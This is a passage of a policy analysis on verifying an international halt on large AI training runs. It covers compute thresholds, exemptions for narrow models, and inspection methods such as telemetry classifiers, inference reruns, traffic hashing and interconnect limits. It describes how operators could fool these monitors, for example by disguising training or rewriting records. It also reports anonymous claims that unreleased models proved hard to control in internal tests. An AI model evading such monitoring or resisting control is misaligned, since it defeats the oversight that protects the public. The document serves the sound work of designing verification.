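The limits would become more restrictive over time because narrow models are growing too. ESM3 took nearly 300 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, which came out three years earlier. The two models do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't give a growth rate, but it suggests that a rule affecting a couple of biological models today could affect many more during a long halt.

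### Narrow AI under the higher limits

None of the five systems would need a training licence under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*, since both require licences starting at 10^25 FLOP. A narrow model would have to use more than four times as much training compute as Evo 2 to reach that threshold, so exemptions matter much less in these plans.

ControlAI, the group behind *A Narrow Path*, proposes the same licence level for the United States in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The paper praises specialised AI, but its proposed training licence depends on compute, whatever the model is for. Purpose would matter later, when a developer who wanted to build a product on a licensed model would have to declare what the product was for and which sectors would use it. Products similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval unless they were significantly more capable.

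Some of ControlAI's bans apply below the compute threshold. One forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems, which could prohibit a narrow tool that searches for better network designs. In an online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one of its writers explained that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning those discovered by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A reader correctly replied that this definition describes nearly all useful AI today. AlphaFold and ChatGPT are both found systems, for example, but the ban would not affect AlphaFold because it applies only to systems that someone uses to improve AI.

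In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre rates systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence as well as compute. Its appendixes give AlphaFold as an example of strong intelligence and self-driving cars as an example of strong autonomy, but classify neither as strongly general. Under this scheme, developers need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one of these three respects, though it may need a safety review before use. A system that is strong in two has to be registered and independently audited. A car that drove as well as an expert human would seem to be strong in both autonomy and intelligence, and would then need registration and an audit.

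Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm from systems that are strong in all three respects. A developer could avoid this liability if an approved auditor accepted its case that the system was narrow. *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, says self-driving cars would keep their present regulation without the extra liability. Narrow systems would still be subject to the cap of 10^27 FLOP, which covers any model.

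Aguirre's way of counting compute could bring some small models under these rules. If a company used a large general model to produce training data for a small medical one, the medical model's total would include the compute used to train the large model. A medical model that took 10^21 FLOP to train could then count as more than 10^25. Under the MIRI draft, the same model would probably be unrestricted.

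### Deciding what is narrow

A FLOP count doesn't show whether a model was trained on X-rays or the whole internet. Exempting narrow systems therefore requires someone to decide what a model is for, and developers have an interest in that decision. ControlAI warns that a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. Even if the company declared that use honestly, the model could do much more.

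Aguirre defines a narrow system as one designed and trained to do a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A model that marks tumours on scans easily fits this definition, but a medical assistant that talks to patients does not, because it needs to understand ordinary language, reason about unfamiliar problems and know something about work, diet and family life. Developers would probably train it on much the same text as a general chatbot. The assistant would be a medical product with general abilities, and it is unclear from the words "medical technology" in the draft whether it should qualify.

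Specialisation is also a poor guide to whether a model advances AI. A model trained only to write software serves one profession, but it would be among the worst candidates for an exemption, because writing software is a large part of AI research. The draft's rule on research works better here than its list of industries because it is based on whether the work advances general cognitive capabilities, though that is also harder to check.

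Narrow models can also be dangerous. Researchers once repurposed MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The experiment did not give anyone a weapon, because making a toxic molecule is harder than predicting its toxicity. But it does count against the rule in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI laws, that narrow systems do not pose the risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

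In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger and an AI tool to a chainsaw, which can still do harm. A halt aimed at superintelligence would address only the first danger, so harms from narrow systems would need separate laws.

### The lower trigger for biological data

The United States briefly had a rule that treated one kind of narrow model more strictly than general ones. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

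The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed that trigger by factors of 10 and 20. They are also the only two systems in the table that would need an exemption from the MIRI draft's ban. They have the strongest claim to one, because they are useful to medicine and cannot hold a conversation, but they are also the type of model that the US government once wanted to watch most closely. Both policies can be reasonable, since the draft aims to prevent superintelligence and the order was also concerned with weapons. But a Director-General who considered only the danger of superintelligence could approve a model that a biosecurity official would have stopped.

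The order's wording was hard to apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that regulators may be unable to verify how much biological data went into a model, and that models trained on mixed data are hard to classify. For example, a developer that trained a model with 10^24 FLOP on 60% ordinary text and 40% DNA would have spent about 4×10^23 FLOP on biology, four times the trigger. If "primarily" means more than half, the developer would not have had to report the model.

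Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have less trouble with this, because they could examine all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. They could also attach conditions to an exemption. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and inspectors could require other developers to do the same. Nobody would examine the training data for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Some dangerous biological or chemical models may need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them. For those models, governments would have to rely on other controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

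### What an inspector would need to see

The training data would usually be the best evidence that a system is narrow. A model trained only on labelled X-rays cannot learn to write computer code. Inspectors would need to sample the files themselves, because they could be mislabelled. A developer could, for example, disguise English text as protein data by encoding it in the 20 letters used to write protein sequences. Comparing samples with public protein databases would probably expose this. Inspectors would also need to check that the developer didn't swap in other data after approval. This check matters most for an exemption above 10^24 FLOP, because a training run of that size could otherwise produce a new general model close to the frontier of 2025.

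The model's design provides weaker evidence. The transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, also works well on proteins and driving video, so an inspector who saw one in the code would learn very little about the model's purpose. The form of the outputs is more informative. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of atoms, so it would be of little use as a chatbot, and a model that can produce only a weather map is much easier to classify than one that produces text.

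Inspectors could then test saved copies of the model on tasks outside its field. A cancer-screening model that could also solve programming problems should lose its exemption. A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one, because proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one, and developers can train a model to do badly on chosen tests. The technical body could partly address this by giving its copy a little extra training on general tasks and measuring how quickly the copy improved.

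All this would expose valuable and private information. The data for a cancer model might include patients' scans and histories. A drug company's data could reveal which compounds it was testing, and a car company's video shows people's faces and number plates. Scher and colleagues' draft includes supervised, logged access and protection against copying, which are intended to safeguard personal and health information, trade secrets, classified data and bank records.

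The technical body can also ask for the model itself, which is harder to protect. The model may be a drug company's most valuable asset, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The draft provides for "robust security practices" but leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. Hospitals could reduce the risk of exposing patients by removing names before training. Inspectors could also run their checking software on the hospital's own systems and take away only the results, which the draft seems to allow.

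Aguirre's cryptographic proofs could show that nobody had changed the data after approval, so inspectors wouldn't need to look at it again. Somebody would still have to examine the data once and decide that it was narrow.

### How many exemptions to allow

Those who want to limit exemptions can point out that few narrow systems need one. Only two of the five in the table would be banned, and one of those would barely exceed the limit. Each exemption requires experts to study unfamiliar data and gives a developer a lawful reason to assemble the hardware for a large run. If medical models were the easiest to get approved, companies would have good reason to describe their general models as medical. More exempt work would also require more chips. The draft lets the United States and China cap chip production, with room for "modest expansion for approved applications", and a long list of these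 would make that cap hard to maintain.

Refusing an exemption, however, does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that was never found. At the prices MIRI used, the Evo 2 run would cost a little over $2 million, which a research institute can afford, so the ban would affect scientists as well as large companies. Generous exemptions could also make the halt last longer, because governments under pressure to allow better medicine might otherwise raise the general limit, which would permit chatbots and coding models too.

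The evidence supports basing exemptions more on a model's data and outputs than on its industry. Inspectors could approve large models of proteins, weather or medical images fairly confidently, with an extra biosecurity check for the biological ones. They would have little basis for approving a large new model trained on general text, even if a hospital wanted it. That would rule out new medical assistants above the limit, but hospitals could still adapt an existing general model within the limit on post-training.

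## Existing models in use, and how to tell inference from training

Under the MIRI draft, people may keep running every model that exists when the agreement takes effect. Since large training runs would have stopped, running these models would occupy most of the chips in declared data centres, and checking that use would be the inspectors' largest task. The chips that answer users' questions can also train a new model, so an inspector who finds 100,000 chips in the right building, all switched on, still doesn't know whether their owner is complying.

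A low limit leaves very little room for error in verification. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so a banned run of that size would need 0.03% of the year's total. A run of 10^27 FLOP, where *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* begin their bans, would need about a third of the total, and much cruder checks would catch it.

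### What the MIRI draft asks of data centres

Article VII of the draft requires governments to accept continuous, on-site verification of everything the chips in a declared data centre do. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 100,000 chips. Inspectors could work in the building, install tamper-proof cameras and measure the power, heat and network traffic. The company would declare what its chips had been doing, and the Coalition Technical Body could rerun some of that work to check the declaration. The body could also limit the chips' communication speed, calculation speed or numerical precision if that made banned work easier to recognise. If no available method gave enough assurance, the company would have to switch the chips off.

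Scher and colleagues would let the technical body monitor different buildings in different ways. A company that used to train leading models might face the closest checks, because its data centres are the best equipped to do so again. A military site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but other members might think it unfair, and rivals would most want to see the sites with the lightest checks.

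Governments already accept constant monitoring in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stood outside each other's former missile factories. They could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not go inside. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring from outside a data centre would give some clues about the work inside, but not enough to rule out a banned run.

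The article leaves the choice of methods open because few of them are ready. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the field in 2024 and found that most approaches needed years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. They expected that a chip's work would be difficult to identify from measurements such as power consumption if a state was trying to conceal it. Several projects in 2026 tested or designed specific methods. Nearly all this work comes from MIRI's staff and collaborators, who want a halt to be possible, so tests by researchers with no stake in the matter would be valuable.

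### Power and memory readings

A chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic reveal much about its work without exposing the data it processes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already report, including those three. Collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the chips. An existing method that reads more detailed counters makes the same work take between 13 and 54 times as long.

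A chip that is training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as one doing inference, because of the backward pass. But a single reading isn't enough to tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the range typical of training.

They therefore looked at how the readings changed over 30-second windows, for example whether power rose and fell in a regular cycle. They calculated 166 quantities from each window and gave them to a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. The classifier was a random forest, which takes the most common answer from several hundred simple decision trees. It determines whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training.

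To build and test the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 1,400 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200. The runs included training AI models with up to 70 billion parameters, answering questions with DeepSeek-V3, simulating physics, rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work as training. When they tested it on a model of chip left out of the examples it learned from, its accuracy was above 99%.

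Over five rounds, they also disguised training as other work and improved the classifier in response. On average it recognised about 95% of disguises of a kind it had not seen, and at least 99.6% when the training used several chips together. It recognised only 43% to 87% of disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings, so inspectors would have good reason to keep their own version secret.

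In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a false-alarm rate of 3.1% would mean about 3,100 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. The real figure might be much lower, since the classifier made no mistakes on ordinary, undisguised work when it had examples from the same models of chip. It might also be higher, because Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference in which one system serves many users at once, which is what most chips would be doing under a halt.

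Inspectors would also have to add up the computing used for the training that the classifier detects, because some training would be legal. The classifier can identify training, but it doesn't show whether the run was approved or how large it is. At the speed assumed above, a run reaches the draft's monitoring limit after about 2,800 H100-hours. A university that fine-tuned a model on eight H100s for a day would use 192 H100-hours, so the monitoring would not apply to it. If the classifier found 50,000 H100-hours of related training that nobody had declared, inspectors would ask for an explanation.

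The largest test used eight chips in one server, while a leading model may use thousands of chips across many servers. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, not those made by Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei. Most importantly, their results depend on the readings being genuine. A data centre's owner controls its software, so inspectors would need hardware that protects the readings inside the chip, signs them before sending them out and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

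Until such hardware exists, inspectors could check some of the readings from outside. Rahman and Tajdari metered one desktop computer at the wall socket and compared the result with the power use that its chip reported. During ordinary work, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Meters on every server rack would cost little compared with the chips, but they would check only one of the nine readings.

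### Running the same work again

Power readings show what kind of work a chip is doing. To check whether it did the specific work its owner declared, inspectors can rerun the declared model on a sample of past questions and compare the new answers with the originals. In compute accounting, they would use this method to check the operator's register.

One obstacle is that two honest runs can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it started with 100 + 0.4, it would round the sum to 100, add the other 0.4 and round to 100 again. If it started with 0.4 + 0.4, it would get 0.8 and then round 100.8 to 101. A real chip keeps more digits, but it adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware and software. If inspectors have to tolerate small differences, they can't be sure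 that a near match is honest.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this apparent randomness comes from missing information. The results matched down to the last bit if he held five things constant:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests that the chips process together

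Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would need to record just one extra whole number per step. Cankaya got these results without slowing the software down. An earlier approach, which made the output independent of batch size, produced about 20% fewer tokens.

He tested models from several developers, including Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, on rented NVIDIA chips. A100s from two cloud companies gave identical results. The exceptions were some models stored in a compressed integer format, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Changing a software component solved the problem for one Qwen model. An agreement could require operators to use components that give repeatable results.

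Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For one type of layer in a small Qwen model (4 billion parameters), it reproduced every intermediate result from four types of NVIDIA chip. In another test, it matched all 71 million numbers that he compared in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. With such a program, Chinese inspectors, for example, could check an American data centre without owning the same chips or trusting American hardware to do the checking.

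Inspectors wouldn't have to run much of the work again. If a fraction p of the records are false and inspectors choose k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Checking 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of finding a problem if one record in a thousand was false. Cankaya estimates that checking that many typical conversations with a large model would take about 3.8×10^18 operations. Three modern server processors could do this in a day, or perhaps 30 once the extra work of imitating the rounding is included.

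This makes the small margin for error at 10^24 FLOP much less daunting. If a banned run took 0.03% of a year's chip-hours in the data centre with 100,000 H100s, and the operator recorded those hours as ordinary inference, inspectors would need about 9,400 samples over the year for a 95% chance of finding a false record. If the operator did the whole run in one week, it would take 1.7% of that week's chip-hours, and 180 samples that week would be enough. These figures assume that each record represents the same amount of computing and that inspectors can sample from all of them. Even if inspectors needed ten times as many samples, the checks would still be practical.

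A matching answer proves that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same time. The batch size can also help them detect undeclared requests, because in most current software an extra request in a batch can change the rounding of the others.

Cankaya's method covers only inference, so inspectors would have to supervise approved training runs in other ways. His rounding program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. Several mixture-of-experts models gave repeatable results on real chips, and he expects the program could cover them without new kinds of arithmetic.

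The method is also intrusive. Inspectors need the model's weights, which may be a company's most valuable secret, and the sampled conversations, which might include a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's notes. Scher and Thiergart proposed doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but called this "a tall order." The checks can run on ordinary processors, which removes one reason for distrust, but someone still has to guard the data centre.

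### A record of everything that enters and leaves

An operator that kept its own register could rewrite it before the inspectors chose their samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would prevent this by making a permanent record of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

The device would be on the cables that connect the chips to the internet. As data passed through, the device would calculate a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the original, so inspectors could store the hashes without learning what users had asked. Later they would choose a few and demand the matching data. The operator would send it to a secure facility, which would calculate the hashes again and rerun the model to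 see whether it gave the recorded answers. An operator that had changed or invented a record could not produce data with the right hash.

Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, would give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sent, so the operator could confirm that only hashes reached the inspectors. The device would also replace details in the traffic that could carry a hidden message and send everything out on a fixed schedule. The schedule might delay an answer by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which few users would notice. When the device needed a random number, it would combine one from each side, chosen without seeing the other's.

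Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own message of 200 bytes:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4×10^10 bytes a second

Over a year that comes to about 1.26 million terabytes. Hard drives to hold it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since most of each message is repetitive packaging, and storing the text more efficiently could save most of the money.

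Nobody has built the device, but its main components are already on sale, and stock exchanges and armed forces use similar ones. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They also want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. The design depends on the monitored cables being the only way for data to leave the building, so inspectors would have to search for other connections, including wireless ones.

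The device is better at keeping the results of undeclared work inside a data centre than at preventing the work. An operator could still train a banned model there, even if it then had trouble getting the model out. That might be good enough for a law meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, but a halt is meant to stop anyone from creating the model at all. Inspectors would therefore need a reliable traffic record mainly to check that declared inference had filled the chips' time.

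### Slower connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how quickly groups of chips communicate. In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and must combine their updates after every step. During inference, each copy can respond to users without exchanging data with the others.

At two bytes per parameter, training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would require each copy to send about 1.3 terabytes of corrections at every step. At one megabyte a second, a single step would take more than two weeks, and a training run needs many thousands of steps.

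Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that Scher supervised, using two servers with two A100 chips each. Training two small language models produced between 2 and 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. They were concerned that pictures and video might need much more than text. Image generation, the most demanding kind of inference they tried, peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of one megabyte a second, which no inference they tested exceeded once the model was running.

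They also tried a training method designed to communicate much less. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second still stood out. Their prototype cost little, and they expect engineers could install something similar elsewhere in a couple of weeks. It measures only the amount of traffic, so inspectors don't have to read its contents.

The right limit would depend on the hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a modern server group of 72 chips could need about 1.4 megabytes a second just to receive questions and return answers, which is more than their proposed limit. A limit suited to their four older chips would therefore slow a lawful chatbot on new ones. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeds the limit. They suggest sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust, which could check whether the operator was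 allowed to run that model.

A bigger problem under a halt is that limiting connections between groups of chips doesn't prevent training within one group. At the H100's speed, a group of 72 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on post-training, in about 16 days and 10^24 in a little over five months, but would need more than 400 years to reach 10^27. Slow connections could therefore enforce a high limit on training compute almost by themselves, but with a limit as low as MIRI's, inspectors would still have to monitor each group. Reinforcement learning is a particular concern because it consists largely of inference and may need much less communication than the training in these tests.

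The prototype ran entirely on software that the operator controlled, so it could not have convinced a suspicious rival. Four chips are also a very small sample of how AI companies work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test experiments or scientific computing, either of which might exceed the limit for innocent reasons.

### What inspectors could use now

If a halt began next month, the simplest of these measures would be to replace fast cables with slow ones. Scher and colleagues observe that, with the training methods of 2025, chips joined by low-speed cables can run inference but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. An inspector can check the cables by looking at them, without trusting any software. The table shows how much of each method is available and what the operator would have to reveal.

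| Method | Available now | Still missing | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and memory readings | Software for existing NVIDIA chips; separate power meters | Chips that guarantee genuine readings; tests on large clusters | Nine readings from each chip, but no code or data |
| Running work again | Record-keeping; reruns on matching chips | A facility both sides trust; rounding software for larger models | Weights, software details and sampled conversations, inside the facility |
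| Traffic records | Components only | A working device; reliable searches for other connections | Hashes, with the original data for samples going only to the facility |
| Slower connections | Low-speed cables; software monitors | Tamper-resistant limiters; tests on working data centres | Network layout and amount of traffic |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes checks on what chips are used for among the methods that regulators could introduce in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald focus on American export controls but expect the same methods to help with international agreements. However, an exporter can refuse to supply a customer who won't cooperate, while a halt would need methods that work between two powerful states that already own the chips.

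Scher and Thiergart also considered attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicated with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site with permission to follow cables, open cabinets and compare the equipment with the operator's plans. Data centre owners might find these visits more disruptive than the automatic readings that would eventually replace them.

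The methods also make up for one another's weaknesses. Slow connections between groups of chips would make a large training run difficult, power readings would flag training within each group, and reruns would test the operator's explanation. Reruns would also identify the model, because different weights give different answers. Power readings and traffic limits can't reliably identify it, so relying on them alone is acceptable only if it doesn't matter which existing model people run.

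### When running a model is the danger

Barnett accepts unrestricted inference only if no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help develop another model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model that was harmless in conversation but very good at AI research would therefore count.

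If such a model existed, inspectors could no longer ignore small groups of chips. The largest leading open models have about a terabyte of weights, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring. The draft's memory limit makes it harder to train a large model on unmonitored chips, but people could still run one.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would produce 32,000 tokens a second, enough to run 640 copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each. A small cluster would probably be less efficient, and AI researchers also need computing for their experiments, so this would not match a laboratory with 640 staff and a large data centre. But if the copies found much better training methods, they could weaken every compute limit in the agreement without starting a large training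 run.

Inspectors would then have to examine the content of the work. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher considers using automatic classifiers to search users' questions, the models' answers and the models' use of other software for signs of banned research. AI companies already look for attempts to make biological weapons in a similar way, though it is unclear how much they miss. Scher concludes that the approach could give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the chip clusters able to run such a model, since anyone avoiding it could use a cluster that inspectors had not found.

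This kind of monitoring would also intrude much more on privacy. Reruns require a few thousand conversations, but here a machine would read all of them. It would have to tell whether a programmer was fixing an ordinary website or improving a training method, and both might involve similar code. Barnett's alternative is to verify that chips run only approved models. Inspectors could then check the weights and leave most conversations alone, but they would have to check every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model. He thinks containment might be prohibitively difficult either way, and that avoiding training such a model would be far less burdensome.

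If the owner deleted the dangerous model, it could not prove to anyone else that no copy remained. Inspectors could watch a company erase a thousand disks and still not know about another one. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof records of the whole training run might not be enough, since somebody with access to the chips might be able to recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett recommends that governments respond to such a model by at least monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to copy the weights, though this could come too late if someone had already taken a copy.

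Negotiators can tighten a chip limit if they find they set it too loosely, but doing so won't undo the creation of a model that has already been trained. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to prove it. If the developer had published the weights, people in many countries could have copies within hours. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that meets his definition, and before they can be certain that a model would meet it.

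Developments at the leading companies suggest this may be about to happen or may already have happened. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

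These accounts are anonymous, and they don't show that any model meets Barnett's definition. A model can be hard to control in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe. However, an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, which is public evidence of the models' ability. Mills's sources also describe rapid advances in several subjects, including AI research. METR has already attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI's help with research, and Barnett's definition covers models that substantially help to develop a dangerous one. It would be unwise to sign an agreement now on the assumption that every existing model is safe to run.

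In response, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This matters for a halt because some people at the companies have discussed using their strongest models only internally. Internal use would keep the models away from criminals but leave them with the people best able to use them for AI research, the use that worries Barnett most.

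The MIRI draft's general permission seems to cover any model that exists when the agreement takes effect, whether it is a chatbot that millions of people already use or a model that its developer is afraid to release. Negotiators could instead agree on a list of approved models and identify each by a hash of its weights. Inspectors could then rerun samples to check that a data centre was using a listed model. Widely used models would probably be easy to approve, since nobody could recall the open ones and the public has some experience with all of them.

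Unreleased models would be harder to deal with. The United States would have to tell China that they existed, and American companies would have to stop using their best models. China would want to know that nobody was secretly using the models for research, so its inspectors would need the closest access to the buildings that the United States most wanted to protect. The companies could offer to delete the weights, but China could not confirm that they had, so inspectors might have to watch those buildings for as long as the halt lasted.

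## What a model trained at the limit can do

Even if inspectors could verify everything the MIRI draft requires them to, people could still train new models with up to 10^24 FLOP. The capabilities of those models would depend on when they were trained, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

### The same compute at different dates

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which lets Epoch AI compare models released years apart. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. The table below lists Epoch AI's scores for three models, each trained with a little less than 10^24 FLOP. The compute figures are estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

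| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI | Best model at the time | Gap | First model to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 113.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 12.2 | GPT-3.5, 16 months earlier |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | April 2024 | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 116.6 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 10.7 | GPT-3.5, 25 months earlier |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 130.8 | o1, 142.3 | 11.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 7 months earlier |

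The difference between the two Llama models is well within the margin of error, but Phi-4's lead over both is not. In 17 months, the score that a developer could get from this much compute rose by 17 points. The best models improved by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed. (OpenAI released o1 five days after Phi-4. The best model before that scored 136.4, which would make the last gap less than six points.)

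Phi-4 also scored higher than the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and used about 25 times as much training compute (about 2×10^25 FLOP, by the usual outside estimate). If the two were equally capable, the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about sixfold a year.

A single pair of models is weak evidence, though. Phi-4 scored three points above Llama 3.1 405B, which used 45 times as much compute and was less than five months older. The same calculation for that pair gives a fall in required compute of more than ten thousandfold a year, which is absurd. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Meta could have got more from its compute. Microsoft also trained Phi-4 on a lot of text written by other AI models, so some of its ability came from compute that its total leaves out.

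OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about 210,000 H100-hours to train. At 50% utilisation, that is 3.7×10^23 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic or 7.5×10^23 with 8-bit. In *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 48 on its Intelligence Index, ten points below gpt-oss-120B, which took nearly ten times as much training. The smaller model runs on a laptop with a little over 16 GB of memory.

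NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another model below the limit. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, and NVIDIA trained it on 25 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.5×10^23 FLOP. It can reason through problems, use software tools and take in up to a million tokens at once.

By April 2026, both models were already behind others of similar size. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave each about 24 on a revised index, compared with 31 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B and 37 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B. "A4B" and "A3B" mean about 4 billion and 3 billion active parameters. A model with 3 billion active parameters would have to train on 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, and one with 4 billion would need 42 trillion, so the Gemma and Qwen models were probably below the limit or close to it.

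In August 2026, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored nine points above Nemotron 3 Nano on Artificial Analysis' index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a fast proprietary model, scored 52. Nano's score depends on the version of the index. It was about 24 in April but is 15 on version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B vs NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B* uses. Lightning would therefore be 19 or 28 points behind Luna, and at least as far behind the best model of the month. It is unclear how much compute went into Lightning, so it may not fall below the limit.

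The leading models have improved too, with the highest ECI score rising from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A new model trained at the limit today would almost certainly be less capable than models people could lawfully keep using under a halt. For now, then, the 10^24 FLOP limit works as MIRI intends. How long that would last depends on how quickly small training runs improve once the leading models stop improving.

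### Estimates of the rate

MIRI's low estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 using a scaling law that treats a year of better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data. The estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out the gains developers have since made by training models to reason, so it is best read as a description of past progress.

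Barnett's range runs from that figure up to sixtyfold. The high end describes "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to match something a leading model can already do. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because the later developer can train on the leading model's answers. If a halt left the leading models in use, catch-up would be the relevant kind of progress until a small model matched them. Progress beyond that point would probably be slower.

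Some evidence points to a rate below threefold a year for very small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

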